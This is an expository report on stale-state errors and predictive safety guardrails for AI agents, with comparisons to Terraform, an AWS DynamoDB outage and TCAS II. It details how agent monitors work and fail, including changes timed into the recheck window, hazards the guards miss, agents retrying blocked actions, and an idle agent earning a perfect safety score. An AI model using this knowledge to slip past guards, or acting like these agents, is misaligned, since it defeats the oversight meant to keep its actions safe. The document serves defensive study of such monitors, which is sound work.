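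Security engineers call this weakness time of check to time of use (TOCTOU). A program checks a condition and then acts as if it still held, although it may have changed in the meantime. In a typical textbook case, a program checks whether a user may open the file with a certain name, then opens whatever file has that name a moment later. Operating systems reduce the risk by letting programs keep a reference to the file itself instead of its name, or by combining the check and the use in one operation that nothing can interrupt. Web browsers offer agents no such operation, as Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomicity for Agents*, and a page's scripts keep running while the agent decides what to do.

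### How long the gap lasts

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks that involved files, typed commands and web pages. The time from the screenshot to the resulting click or keystroke averaged 6.51 s and ranged from 3.18 s to 13.23 s. If relevant changes happen at random, at an average rate of λ per second, the chance that at least one falls within a gap of t seconds is

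1 − e^(−λt).

If one relevant change occurs per minute on average, λ is 1/60, and the chance that the state changes between the check and the action is 1 − e^(−0.1085), or about 10%, for the average gap. The chance is 5% for the shortest gap and 20% for the longest. Over a task with 20 actions with the average gap, the chance of at least one such change is 89%.

The rate of one change a minute is an assumption. A private folder may change once a week and a share price several times a second. The experiments on agents don't show what rate is typical, because the researchers usually caused the changes on purpose.

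Information may also be old before the agent uses it. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, separate the two delays:

P(a fact still holds at the action) = e^(−λa) × e^(−λb),

where a is the age of the information when the agent decides and b is the time from the decision to the action. Looking the fact up again before deciding reduces a but leaves b as it was. Suppose an agent proposes a change in the evening and a person approves it eight hours later. A fact that changes once a day on average then has a 28% chance of changing during the wait, even if the agent checked it at the last second. A guardrail that forecasts several steps ahead also relies on one reading for longer.

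### Desktop and browser agents

Research on this problem in AI agents is recent, and a 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on it. The earlier, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), introduced TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks involving banking, messages, travel and office work. Each task takes at least two steps. Lilienthal and Hong judged by hand whether a later step relied on something that an earlier step had read and that could have changed since. This was true of 56 tasks, though that count doesn't measure how often such changes happen.

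They then tried to find the vulnerable tasks automatically. A language model read the descriptions of the agent's tools and labelled pairs of tools that were risky to use one after the other, and a monitor watched for those pairs. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. The descriptions didn't include the user's request, which can determine whether the first reading matters.

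Rewriting the requests to discourage such plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. Merging two tools into one, so that the model doesn't generate reasoning between the two calls, cut the average gap from 1.70 s to 0.07 s. With all three measures, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to about five. The hand count found 55 of the 66 original plans vulnerable, so the 12% probably includes only the cases that the automatic detector recognised.

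Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents by changing web pages while the agents were working on them. They used nine pages they had built and five real websites, including eBay and Google Sheets. For each type of change, an agent failed either every case or none.

| Type of change | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | An advertisement takes the place of the item to buy | 7 of 10 |
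| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700, and the user's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time password runs out before the agent enters it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes choose a button by its identity in the page's code, while the others click on a position on the screen. Identifying the right button doesn't help when the price beside it has changed. In the tests on purpose-built pages, each change was timed to fall between the check and the action, so the results show what happens after a change but don't measure how common changes are. Some failures were also mild. In one case, an agent failed if it reported an Apple share price that was a few seconds old.

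Telling an agent in its instructions to watch for page updates made no measurable difference. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a monitor that records changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the agent is planning. If the monitor has recorded a change by the time the agent is ready to act, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested it on one of the agents that had failed every case, with ten runs per case. The agent made the error in all 14 cases without the monitor and in none with it. The monitor added less than 0.05 s per step.

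About 0.13 s still passes between this last check and the action. If the page changed once a minute, a change would fall into that window in 0.2% of actions, compared with 10% for Xu's average gap. Jiang and colleagues also aimed changes at the window, and two or three in every 1,000 attempts succeeded. Their main result counts prevented errors, but cancelling an action can leave the task unfinished. They acknowledge that many sites constantly refresh advertisements and other parts of a page, which would trigger unnecessary alerts.

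Xu tested a similar recheck for the whole desktop. Just before each click, it takes a new screenshot and compares the area around the target, the rest of the screen and the list of open windows with what the agent saw. It stopped the action in all 180 trials in which the experimenter had visibly changed the screen, and took less than 0.1 s.

The recheck raised no false alarms in 30 undisturbed runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10% (at 95% confidence). Little was changing on the test desktop, too. The recheck cancels an action if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the target area change noticeably. On the screen Xu used, that is about as many pixels as in a 64-by-64 square, and a video or an animated advertisement would easily exceed it.

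When a change affected what a click would do but not how the screen looked, the recheck stopped one action in 45, and only because of unrelated flicker. No comparison of screenshots could have detected the change, because the variable that changed did not appear in the images. Xu proposes comparing the page's underlying code as well.

### Previews of changes to servers

A preview gives someone time to study a change before it happens, but it can go out of date while they do. HashiCorp's tool Terraform sets up servers, databases and networks from text files that describe what should exist. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform can first produce a plan by reading the current state of the existing objects, comparing it with the text files, and listing what it would create, change or delete to make the objects match the files. A person or a program reviews the list before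 Terraform applies it.

Even a fresh plan is incomplete. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* explains that the comparison covers the objects managed from the current workspace, so a server somebody set up by hand elsewhere doesn't appear. The plan also doesn't show whether customers still need the data in a database. Users can save time by telling Terraform not to read the real objects first, but this makes the plan even less complete.

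HashiCorp warns that other changes made before a Terraform plan is applied can alter its effect, and advises users to check the final plan again. Normally, the command that applies the changes computes a new plan, which may include a deletion that the first reviewer never saw. Saving the plan prevents this because Terraform then makes only the changes listed in it, according to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*. Terraform also rejects a saved plan if its own record of the system has changed since the plan was made. But if somebody alters a server through the cloud provider's website, that record stays the same, and Terraform may make the approved changes to a system that has changed since they were approved.

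HashiCorp's *State Locking* describes how Terraform locks its record during any operation that could write to it, to keep two users from corrupting it by writing at the same time. Some storage systems don't support this. The lock lasts only as long as the command, so it doesn't cover the hours between a plan and its approval. It also doesn't stop people from making changes without Terraform.

An out-of-date check on a plan caused a large outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the system that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. One program writes new plans for the addresses, and three others apply them independently. Before applying a plan, each of the three programs checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

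1. One program passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. A second program applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones.
3. The first program, still relying on its original check, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second program's clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the service in the region.

Customers could not open new connections to the database for almost three hours, and failures in other services continued until the following afternoon. Each update was a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so the programs never left an address half-updated. But the transaction didn't check whether the plan was still the newest. Repeating that check as part of every update would have prevented the old plan from being applied.

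### Changes that leave the action safe

Many changes that occur between a check and an action are harmless. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit and then waits for approval. During the wait, the customer's display name may change, the limit may fall to £90 or to £50, or a colleague may issue the refund. All four changes affect data that the agent read, but only the £50 limit and the colleague's refund would make the payment wrong.

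A system called ATR records the conditions that justify an action and rechecks those that a change affects. In 210,000 runs, 84,000 of the changes were harmless. ATR never made the agent replan after a harmless change, while a monitor that requires replanning after any change did so all 84,000 times. Neither let a wrong action through. However, the runs repeated only 15 different cases, and its developers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers. When they randomly deleted 5% of the links between critical facts and the actions that depended on them, ATR let through 5% of the dangerous actions.

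In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off more directly on 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access. They paired each harmful change with a harmless one. For example, an agent sees that a copy of a dataset has passed validation and decides to put it into use. Before it does, either the validation result changes to "failed" or an audit counter goes up. Either change raises the record's version number from 17 to 18.

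The researchers compared three guards, which check for a change at the moment the database carries out the action. The first blocks the action after any change in the system, the second after any change to the record concerned, and the third only if a stated condition no longer holds. Without a guard, all the harmful changes led to unsafe actions. They also added five hazards that the stated conditions did not cover.

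| Guard blocks after | Harmless changes blocked (of 1,600) | Harmful changes missed (of 1,600) | Unlisted hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change in the system | 100% | 0% | 2 of 5 |
| Any change to the record | 80% | 0% | 2 of 5 |
| A stated condition fails | 0% | 0% | 5 of 5 |

The condition check avoids false alarms by testing only the listed conditions. It let an agent grant access after the approval had expired, because the condition required only that an approval exist. The two cruder guards blocked that action simply because the record had changed. All three missed a used-up quota and a new reference to a file that an agent was about to delete, since the database stored both facts in other tables.

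The condition check's advantage over the record check grows with the share of changes that are harmless. In another test, 16 programs altered records at random moments while agents paused for 0.3 s before acting. When 10% of the changes were harmless, agents safely completed 38.8% of their actions with the condition check and 37.0% with the record check. When 70% were harmless, the figures were 77.8% and 33.5%. So where most changes matter, a designer who can't list the conditions with confidence loses little by using the record check, and gains some protection against unforeseen hazards.

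A language model can also judge for itself whether a change matters, but weaker models do this badly. Merimi and colleagues gave models plans, such as a dinner booking, together with later news. In some cases, the news described a disruption that would end before the planned activity began. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the plan in all of these cases, while Ministral 8B and Qwen3-235B abandoned it in every one.

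The system must also match news to the plan it affects. In one example, a power cut at a substation spoils a dinner plan, but the notice about it does not mention the restaurant. Searching the news for the name of the chosen option found 25% of the decisive notices. When the model had listed in advance the events that would spoil the plan, a search based on that list found 92%.

### Rechecks, locks, conditions and undoing

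A recheck just before the action is the easiest remedy to add, since it needs no support from the website or database. It works well against randomly timed changes, because few of them happen in the short time between the recheck and the action. Zheng and colleagues tested a guard that read the record, checked it, and then wrote to it as a separate step. With randomly timed changes, at most 0.2% of attempts ended in an unsafe action. When the researchers placed each change between the check and the write, the unsafe rate was 45.5%, the same as with no check. Rechecking also can't help if the monitor can't detect the change.

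A lock stops other programs from changing the state until the action is complete. In Zheng and colleagues' test, locking the record before checking it gave the highest share of safe completions, 89.8% against 74.4% for the condition check, because conflicting changes had to wait. Those locks lasted about half a millisecond, but an agent that holds a lock while it thinks blocks everyone else for seconds or minutes. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several agents at once on ten tasks that required access to the same data. With locks, the agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as they would have by taking turns, and they got stuck waiting for each other an average of 0.81 times per trial.

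Locks also don't stop programs that don't use them, and they protect only what the designer thought to lock. For the file with a new reference, locking the file's record was enough only if the program that added the reference had to take the same lock first. With that requirement, the deletion waited, found the new reference and stopped in all 100 trials. When the deletion looked for references without taking the lock, in all 100 trials it missed one that was still being written.

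With a conditional action, the agent sends the database an instruction such as "issue the refund if nobody has issued it yet", and the database tests the condition and makes the change in one step. Facts stored in the same record therefore can't change between the check and the action, but facts in another system still can. Lyu, Ren and colleagues changed a refund policy after the check in 100 trials. All 100 refunds went through when the condition covered only the order, and none did when it also included the policy's version number.

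The agent's software should supply that version number, because a language model may copy it wrongly. Zheng and colleagues found that when the model supplied it, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe action, because the wrong number sometimes matched the new version. When the software recorded the number, no unsafe action got through.

A blocked agent may also try again. After a harmful change, small open models repeated the forbidden action in 48% of cases when the message reported only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the record. They did so in 1.6% of cases when the message gave the failed condition and the current value. The guard would block these repeated attempts too, but each one is another chance for an unlisted hazard to get through.

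The remaining option is to let agents act on information that may be out of date and repair the damage afterwards. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues describe a case with no attacker. One agent was repairing services that ran a faulty version of a program, while another was preparing a test copy of one of those services. The second agent read the faulty version before the repair, and the first had listed the services to repair before the copy existed. Both agents reported success, but the faulty copy stayed in place, ready to receive customers' traffic at the next release.

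The CoAgent system notifies an agent when something it has read changes. The agent decides whether the change affects its plan and redoes only the affected steps. Every tool must also register in advance how to reverse its effect, so that the system can undo changes made in the wrong order. On the ten tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as having the agents take turns and came within 5% of that method's correctness. Restarting an agent after each conflict was slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

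Undoing an action depends on somebody noticing the error, and agents using a low-cost model misjudged in 5% of trials whether a notification mattered. Other people may also rely on the wrong state before the system corrects it. And some actions can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person. Lyu, Ren and colleagues recommend blocking irreversible actions whenever the system that carries them out can't verify the conditions at that moment.

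## Experiments on guardrails that forecast an agent's actions

Some actions cause harm only several steps later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets up a programming project and changes the operating system's version of Python to get the code running. This solves the immediate problem, so a check on the present action would probably allow it. But other services depend on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system.

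Predictive guardrails, which forecast the consequences of an agent's actions before it takes them, have made agents safer in several tests. But the gains are uneven, and forecasting each step accurately doesn't make the whole task safe.

### From a proposed action to a decision

SafePred monitors agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Its world model is a language model that reads a text description of the screen and writes its forecasts in ordinary sentences.

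1. Before the task, a language model turns safety documents into a policy, a list of rules. One rule requires every action to serve the user's task.
2. The agent proposes an action.
3. The world model receives the action, the screen's contents, the task, the agent's plan and up to seven earlier steps. It forecasts how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task, including any irreversible change.
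4. It compares the forecast with the policy and lists the rules that the action would break. The result is a risk score, which ranges from 0 to 0.8 in the published cases.
5. If the score is at or below a threshold (0.7 in those cases), the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent receives an explanation and a suggested alternative, revises its plan and proposes a new action, which goes through the same check.

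In one case, an agent had written a script that needed administrator rights. It was about to run the script and type the word "password" at the prompt. The world model forecast that the login would fail and that the password might later be exposed in a log, and it scored the action 0.8. The agent then left the prompt for the user to fill in.

The long-term forecast is a single judgement about where the action leads. Chen and colleagues chose not to simulate each later step because errors build up in such simulations and an attack or an outside change can occur at any point.

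### SafePred's results

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o on 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark and 84 web tasks from WASP, in which web pages contain malicious instructions. HarmonyGuard, one of the alternatives to SafePred, checks the agent's current output against a policy and suggests corrections, but makes no forecast.

| Protection | OS-Harm: followed policy | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed policy | WASP: completed |
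|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77% | 55% |
| Policy in the prompt | 92% | 17% | 89% | 62% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

On OS-Harm, SafePred used 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent and took three times as long. HarmonyGuard took as long as SafePred but used only 1.2 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

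The evidence on delayed harm is much more limited. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks. The agent broke the policy in three of them when unprotected and in none with SafePred. When SafePred ran without its long-term forecast, the agent complied only as often as it did unprotected. The general safety prompt also prevented all three violations, but the agent then completed only one of the 44 tasks.

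The paper reports that SafePred completed 35% of the 44 long-term tasks, the same rate as for all 100 tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 44 is 35%. Its other figures imply that SafePred completed 24 of the 56 short-term tasks and so 11 of the long-term ones, only one more than the unprotected agent. Nearly all of the improvement in completion therefore came from the short-term tasks, where the risks are immediate.

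Forecasting also made little difference when guards only had to label recorded steps as safe or unsafe. SafePred was 90.6% accurate, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard and 89.4% for another guard without forecasts. That guard had a lower false-alarm rate than SafePred, 2.5% compared with 4.5%.

### Forecasting in 25 milliseconds

A language model is slow when it reads a long history before every action. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured 7–19 s for each SafePred check. Their own guardrail averages 25 ms because it forecasts a list of numbers instead of sentences.

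A small language model, whose weights stay fixed, converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into numbers. A recurrent network then updates a fixed-size summary of the run so far, so checks don't slow down as the task goes on. From this summary and the proposed action, the network predicts the next state and calculates two scores. One estimates whether the action is dangerous in itself, and the other whether the run is heading towards danger. In training, the target for the second score is 1 one step before a dangerous action, 0.51 two steps before and 0.26 three steps before.

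DreamGuard combines the first score with two running averages of the second, in such a way that several moderate warnings can add up to a strong one. If the weighted values are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the combined score is

1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.79.

Depending on the scores, the action goes ahead, is held or is blocked. DreamGuard doesn't suggest a safer action.

On SafetyDrift, a benchmark for risks that build up over several steps, DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of the unsafe runs and 3.7% of the safe ones. It usually intervened before the first dangerous step, by 3.6 steps on average. But it was trained on other runs from the same benchmark, and the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, with one error in each group. On three other benchmarks, without further training, it flagged 74–77% of unsafe runs and 10–29% of safe ones.

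In one of these, ASSE-Security, Lin and colleagues also tested a version that scored the current state instead of the predicted next one. It detected about as many unsafe runs as the original, but its false-alarm rate was 25.4%, compared with 9.8% for the original, which suggests that the forecast was useful.

Three guards then monitored an agent based on GPT-5.1 as it worked through 100 cases with simulated tools. Of the three, only TS-Guard makes no forecast.

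| Protection | Dangerous cases kept safe (of 48) | Harmless tasks completed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

DreamGuard beat TS-Guard by three cases, which could easily be due to chance. SafePred did far worse than in its developers' tests. However, the tasks were different, and Lin and colleagues connected every guard to the agent in the same simple way, which may not have made full use of SafePred's advice and replanning.

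### Optional and compulsory forecasts

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined the stages between a forecast and a safe result separately. They compared three arrangements:

- **No forecast:** the agent decides alone.
- **Optional forecast:** the agent can ask a world model about an action and is free to ignore the answer.
- **Compulsory forecast:** a guard checks proposed actions before they run and sends risky ones back for revision, as SafePred does.

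The experiments used four models as agents, and each also served as its own world model. The digital tasks, such as processing refunds and reviewing insurance requests, came from a benchmark introduced in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). In these tasks, the agents could reach tools and records they weren't authorized to use. The household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan, came from *IS-Bench* (2025) and took place in a simulator.

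The digital safety score starts at 100. A serious violation usually lowers it by 10 points and a minor one by 5. The household measure is the percentage of runs that completed the task and passed every safety check. Each cell gives the results for no forecast, an optional forecast and a compulsory forecast, in that order.

| Agent | Digital: safety | Digital: completion | Household: completed safely | Household: completed |
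|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 |

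Compulsory forecasts raised the digital safety scores of all four agents by 3–10 points. GLM-5.3-Flash gained the most, equivalent to about one fewer serious violation per task, but its completion fell by 8 points. In the household tasks, compulsory forecasts clearly helped only Gemini-3.7-Flash.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra completed 5.5 percentage points fewer household tasks safely when it had access to a forecasting tool, but it never used the tool. The forecasts can't have caused that drop, although having the tool available might have. In the digital tasks, three sets of runs with Qwen3.5-27B and no forecast gave safety scores between 76.8 and 78.8, so Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is not much larger than the variation between repeats.

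Agents made poor use of optional forecasts. In the digital tasks, they requested a forecast in 25–47% of runs. They changed their next action after about nine in ten forecasts, but the recorded rate at which an unsafe action became safe was at most 20%.

Requiring forecasts also increased token use. Digital tasks used an average of 850,000 tokens instead of 135,000, or 6.3 times as many, and household tasks used 3.2 times as many. Each check repeats much of the history and the policy, and each blocked action requires a new proposal and another check.

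The pattern held with other world models. When Gemini-3.7-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the forecasts for Qwen3.5-27B, requiring them raised safety by 3–4 points and lowered completion by 1–3 points.

### Looking further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts on recorded runs. They gave seven models a run's history and a proposed action, and asked whether that action or a particular later one would break the policy. The latest action they asked about was the sixth in the digital tasks and the third in the household tasks.

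Several models detected far fewer of the risky actions after the first step, but their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Most actions are safe, so a model can miss many of the risky ones with little effect on its accuracy.

The decline was not universal. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate the environments agents work in, kept a comparatively stable detection rate when it judged the later action directly. In the household tasks, some models' results recovered at the third action.

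The test may also demand more than a guardrail needs to do. The model has to predict both what the agent will do and what its actions will cause. If it expects a violation at the fourth action and the violation happens at the third, its answers for both actions count as wrong, even though a warning at the start would have been justified.

### Altered forecasts and a real sandbox

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents used the content of the forecasts by altering it in the digital tasks with compulsory checks. They made one change in each of four versions: removing the explanation, replacing it with unrelated text, garbling its key words or filling the space with empty phrases. These versions kept the original judgement of whether the action was risky, so the guard could still block it. In a fifth version, they reversed the judgement and the advice.

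A further test replaced the forecast with the real outcome. The system ran each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and checked the result against the safety rules. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B, with the product of the two scores as a rough combined measure:

| Information used | Safety | Completion | Safety × completion / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 | 64 |
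| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 | 70 |
| Unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 | 64 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 | 12 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 | 66 |

The reversed forecast produced the highest safety score because the agent got almost nothing done. The guard blocked actions forecast to be safe, which are the great majority, and an agent that takes no action commits no violations. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, the reversed forecast gave a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7. Liu and colleagues had anticipated this problem, so their overall score multiplies safety by a measure based mostly on completion, which gives an idle agent a low score.

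The result with unrelated text suggests that being blocked was enough to keep this agent from some violations, while the explanation helped it find another way to finish the task. GLM-5.3-Flash showed the same pattern. Gemini-3.7-Flash became less safe when the explanation was missing or garbled, so it apparently used the content. The result with unrelated text doesn't show that the forecast was useless, because the guard still acted on the original judgement.

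With sandbox results, Qwen3.5-27B still lost about 15 safety points per task, equivalent to one or two serious violations. Gemini-3.7-Flash benefited more, with a safety score of 82.4 compared with 72.2 for ordinary forecasts, but it also still broke rules. Some of these violations may have involved rules that the sandbox checks didn't cover. A correct result for one action also doesn't show what the agent will do next.

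Lin and colleagues describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link. A sandbox would correctly show that the move exposes nothing to the public. Only the later link makes the move dangerous, and when the agent proposes that link, the guard must still account for the confidential file in the folder.

A correct warning can also fail to prevent harm. In one household run, an agent was about to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent again proposed pouring, the world model's output stated that the strip was still on but scored the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the guard let the agent pour. The run failed both the safety check and the task.

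Agents sometimes treated a low score as permission. One agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it. The forecast showed no violations, so the agent filed the report unchanged. The audit recorded a breach of a rule about access to a related case.

### The case for trained forecasters

Supporters of predictive guardrails can reply that Zhao and colleagues used general-purpose models to guide the agents, and that a model trained to forecast risk may do better. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained such a model, VANGUARD, on 75,180 partial runs. It first summarizes what is likely to happen, then judges whether the run is safe. In training, a summary earns a higher reward for matching what happened and for leading to the right judgement.

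They mainly argue that whether an action is dangerous may depend on an earlier task. In their example, an agent has set up graphics software that needs a particular version of a driver. Later, to train an AI model, it plans to install a newer driver that would break the earlier setup. Installing a driver is normally harmless, so a guard has to connect the two tasks to detect the problem.

VANGUARD reduced the average rate of unsafe outcomes across four benchmarks from 39.7% to 7.1%, while six other defences averaged 23.0%. The difference was largest on LPS-Bench, which tests long plans on a computer. VANGUARD reduced unsafe outcomes there from 84.2% to 7.5%, while the best of the other defences reduced them to 32.3%.

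Xiong and colleagues also tested how much forecasting helped on three of the benchmarks. A version of VANGUARD trained without forecasting let through 14.9% of unsafe outcomes on average, compared with 7.2% for the full model. The rate fell to 5.2% when they gave VANGUARD a summary of what actually happened next, so its own forecasts provided most of the benefit that perfect forecasts would have.

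However, VANGUARD needed access to much of the run. When it had only the first quarter, the average rate of unsafe outcomes was 28.0%, and the rate on LPS-Bench was 49.8%. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that distant risks are hard to detect. The results also provide little evidence about false alarms, because Xiong and colleagues measured the completion of harmless tasks on only one benchmark, where the rate was 68.0% both with VANGUARD and with no guard.

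Training can also make a small model more useful as a forecaster, though the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on forecasts from larger ones. With this model, SafePred followed the policy in 94% of OS-Harm tasks, compared with 99% for the best large model and 92–94% for open models without the extra training. The training examples also came from OS-Harm, so the test doesn't show how well the small model handles unfamiliar tasks. The small model used nearly as many tokens as the large one. DreamGuard offers a much larger saving, but its false-alarm rate rose on unfamiliar benchmarks.

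Chen and colleagues don't propose replacing checks on the present action with forecasts. A simple rule, such as a ban on changing the system's version of Python, can prevent some delayed harms. Forecasts are most useful for dangers that nobody has listed and actions that are usually harmless but become dangerous after a particular earlier step.

### Environments where only the agent acts

In most of the digital tasks that Zhao and colleagues used, each run begins with the same stored data, and only the tool calls made during the run change it. According to *IS-Bench*, its simulator models only the changes caused by the agent's own actions. Both tests therefore rely on the frozen-environment assumption, so they can't show how accurate a forecast remains when a colleague edits the same record or a person walks into the kitchen.

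Slow forecasts may make this problem worse. Xu measured an average gap of 6.5 s. If one relevant change happens per minute, the chance of a change during that gap is 10%. A forecast that adds 8 s to the gap would raise the chance to 21%, while DreamGuard's 25 ms would make almost no difference.

The benchmarks also contain a far higher share of unsafe runs than ordinary work does. On ASSE-Security, DreamGuard detected 77% of unsafe runs and flagged 9.8% of safe ones. If these rates held in a workplace where one run in 1,000 was unsafe, DreamGuard would raise about 127 false alarms for every unsafe run it detected.

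Delayed harm is especially hard to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly cover immediate violations and rarely model effects over many steps. An evaluator can mark a password stored in plain text as a violation, but the test run ends before anyone could steal it. Such tests can't show how often the forecast harm would have happened, or how many of the blocked actions would have been harmless.

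## The service record of aircraft collision warnings

Airliners have carried TCAS II, a safety monitor based on straight-line prediction, for more than 30 years. Its intended successor is ACAS X. The United States began to require TCAS II after an airliner and a light aircraft collided near Cerritos, California, in 1986, killing 82 people. The system's service record includes a 2025 collision at a height where it gives pilots no instructions.

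### How TCAS II decides

TCAS II sends radio signals to the transponders of other aircraft, which reply with their altitude. According to the UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, its nominal range is 14 nautical miles. It cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. It also measures bearing too coarsely to work out which way the other aircraft is heading, as the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) explains. (The NTSB investigates transport accidents in the United States.) TCAS II therefore estimates the time to closest approach from distance alone:

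time = range / closing speed.

This time equals the TCPA of the earlier proofs if the aircraft are on a collision course, and is longer if they will miss each other. TCAS II also divides the difference in altitude by the rate at which it is shrinking.

Pilots receive two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") prompts them to look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb", is an instruction they must follow at once, even if a controller has told them otherwise. According to slides by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, a traffic advisory is triggered when the calculated time to closest approach falls below a threshold of 20 s to 48 s, depending on altitude. An aircraft closer than a minimum distance of 0.3 to 1.3 nautical miles also triggers one, because an aircraft that is slowly catching up can be very close while the calculated time is still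 long.

For an airliner cruising level at 30,000 ft, the thresholds are 48 s for a traffic advisory and 35 s for an instruction.

1. Another aircraft is 12 nautical miles ahead and 960 ft lower. The two are closing at 900 knots, or 0.25 nautical miles per second, and the other aircraft is climbing at 20 ft/s.
2. The horizontal time is 12/0.25 = 48 s, and the vertical time is 960/20 = 48 s. The pilots hear "Traffic, traffic".
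3. After another 13 s, the aircraft are 8.75 nautical miles and 700 ft apart. Both times are now 35 s, so TCAS II prepares an instruction.
4. It calculates the effect of climbing and of descending, assuming that the pilot reacts after 5 s and accelerates at g/4 to 1,500 ft/min. Either manoeuvre would move the airliner about 710 ft by the time the aircraft meet, and the minimum at this altitude is 600 ft.
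5. It chooses the climb, because a descent would take the airliner through the other aircraft's altitude. If the other aircraft also has TCAS II, the two systems coordinate so that their instructions do not conflict.

The calculation assumes that the other aircraft will keep a constant velocity, so that aircraft can cancel the effect of the instruction by climbing more steeply. TCAS II repeats the calculation about once a second and can order a steeper climb or reverse the instruction, but less time is then left to avoid a collision.

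### Evidence that it prevents collisions

Midair collisions are too rare to show the benefit of the warnings directly. In a chart by Katz and colleagues (2025) that starts in 1970, the ten-year average stays below 0.1 midair collisions per million flight hours. Better radar or air traffic control could also explain a fall in such a small number.

If a pilot follows an alert to climb and the aircraft pass safely, nobody knows whether they would have collided without it. Analysts therefore simulate encounters based on real traffic, with and without the warning system. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, estimates that such systems reduce the risk of a midair collision there by a factor of about five. This is good evidence that a crude prediction can be very useful, although such estimates depend on assumptions about how reliably pilots respond.

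### Level-offs and pilots who do something else

Many unnecessary instructions arise when an aircraft climbs quickly towards an altitude 1,000 ft below another and then levels off, as its controller intended. TCAS II has no information about the planned level-off. If the aircraft is climbing at 50 ft/s and is 1,200 ft below an airliner, TCAS II predicts that it will reach the airliner's altitude in only 24 s. Pilots and controllers often regard the resulting instruction as a nuisance. But *VR-TCAP Validation report for new possible altitude capture laws*, from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, points out that if the aircraft failed to level off, only a few seconds would remain (20 s in this example). The pilot's intention is a hidden variable, so the two cases look the same until the aircraft levels off or continues past its assigned altitude.

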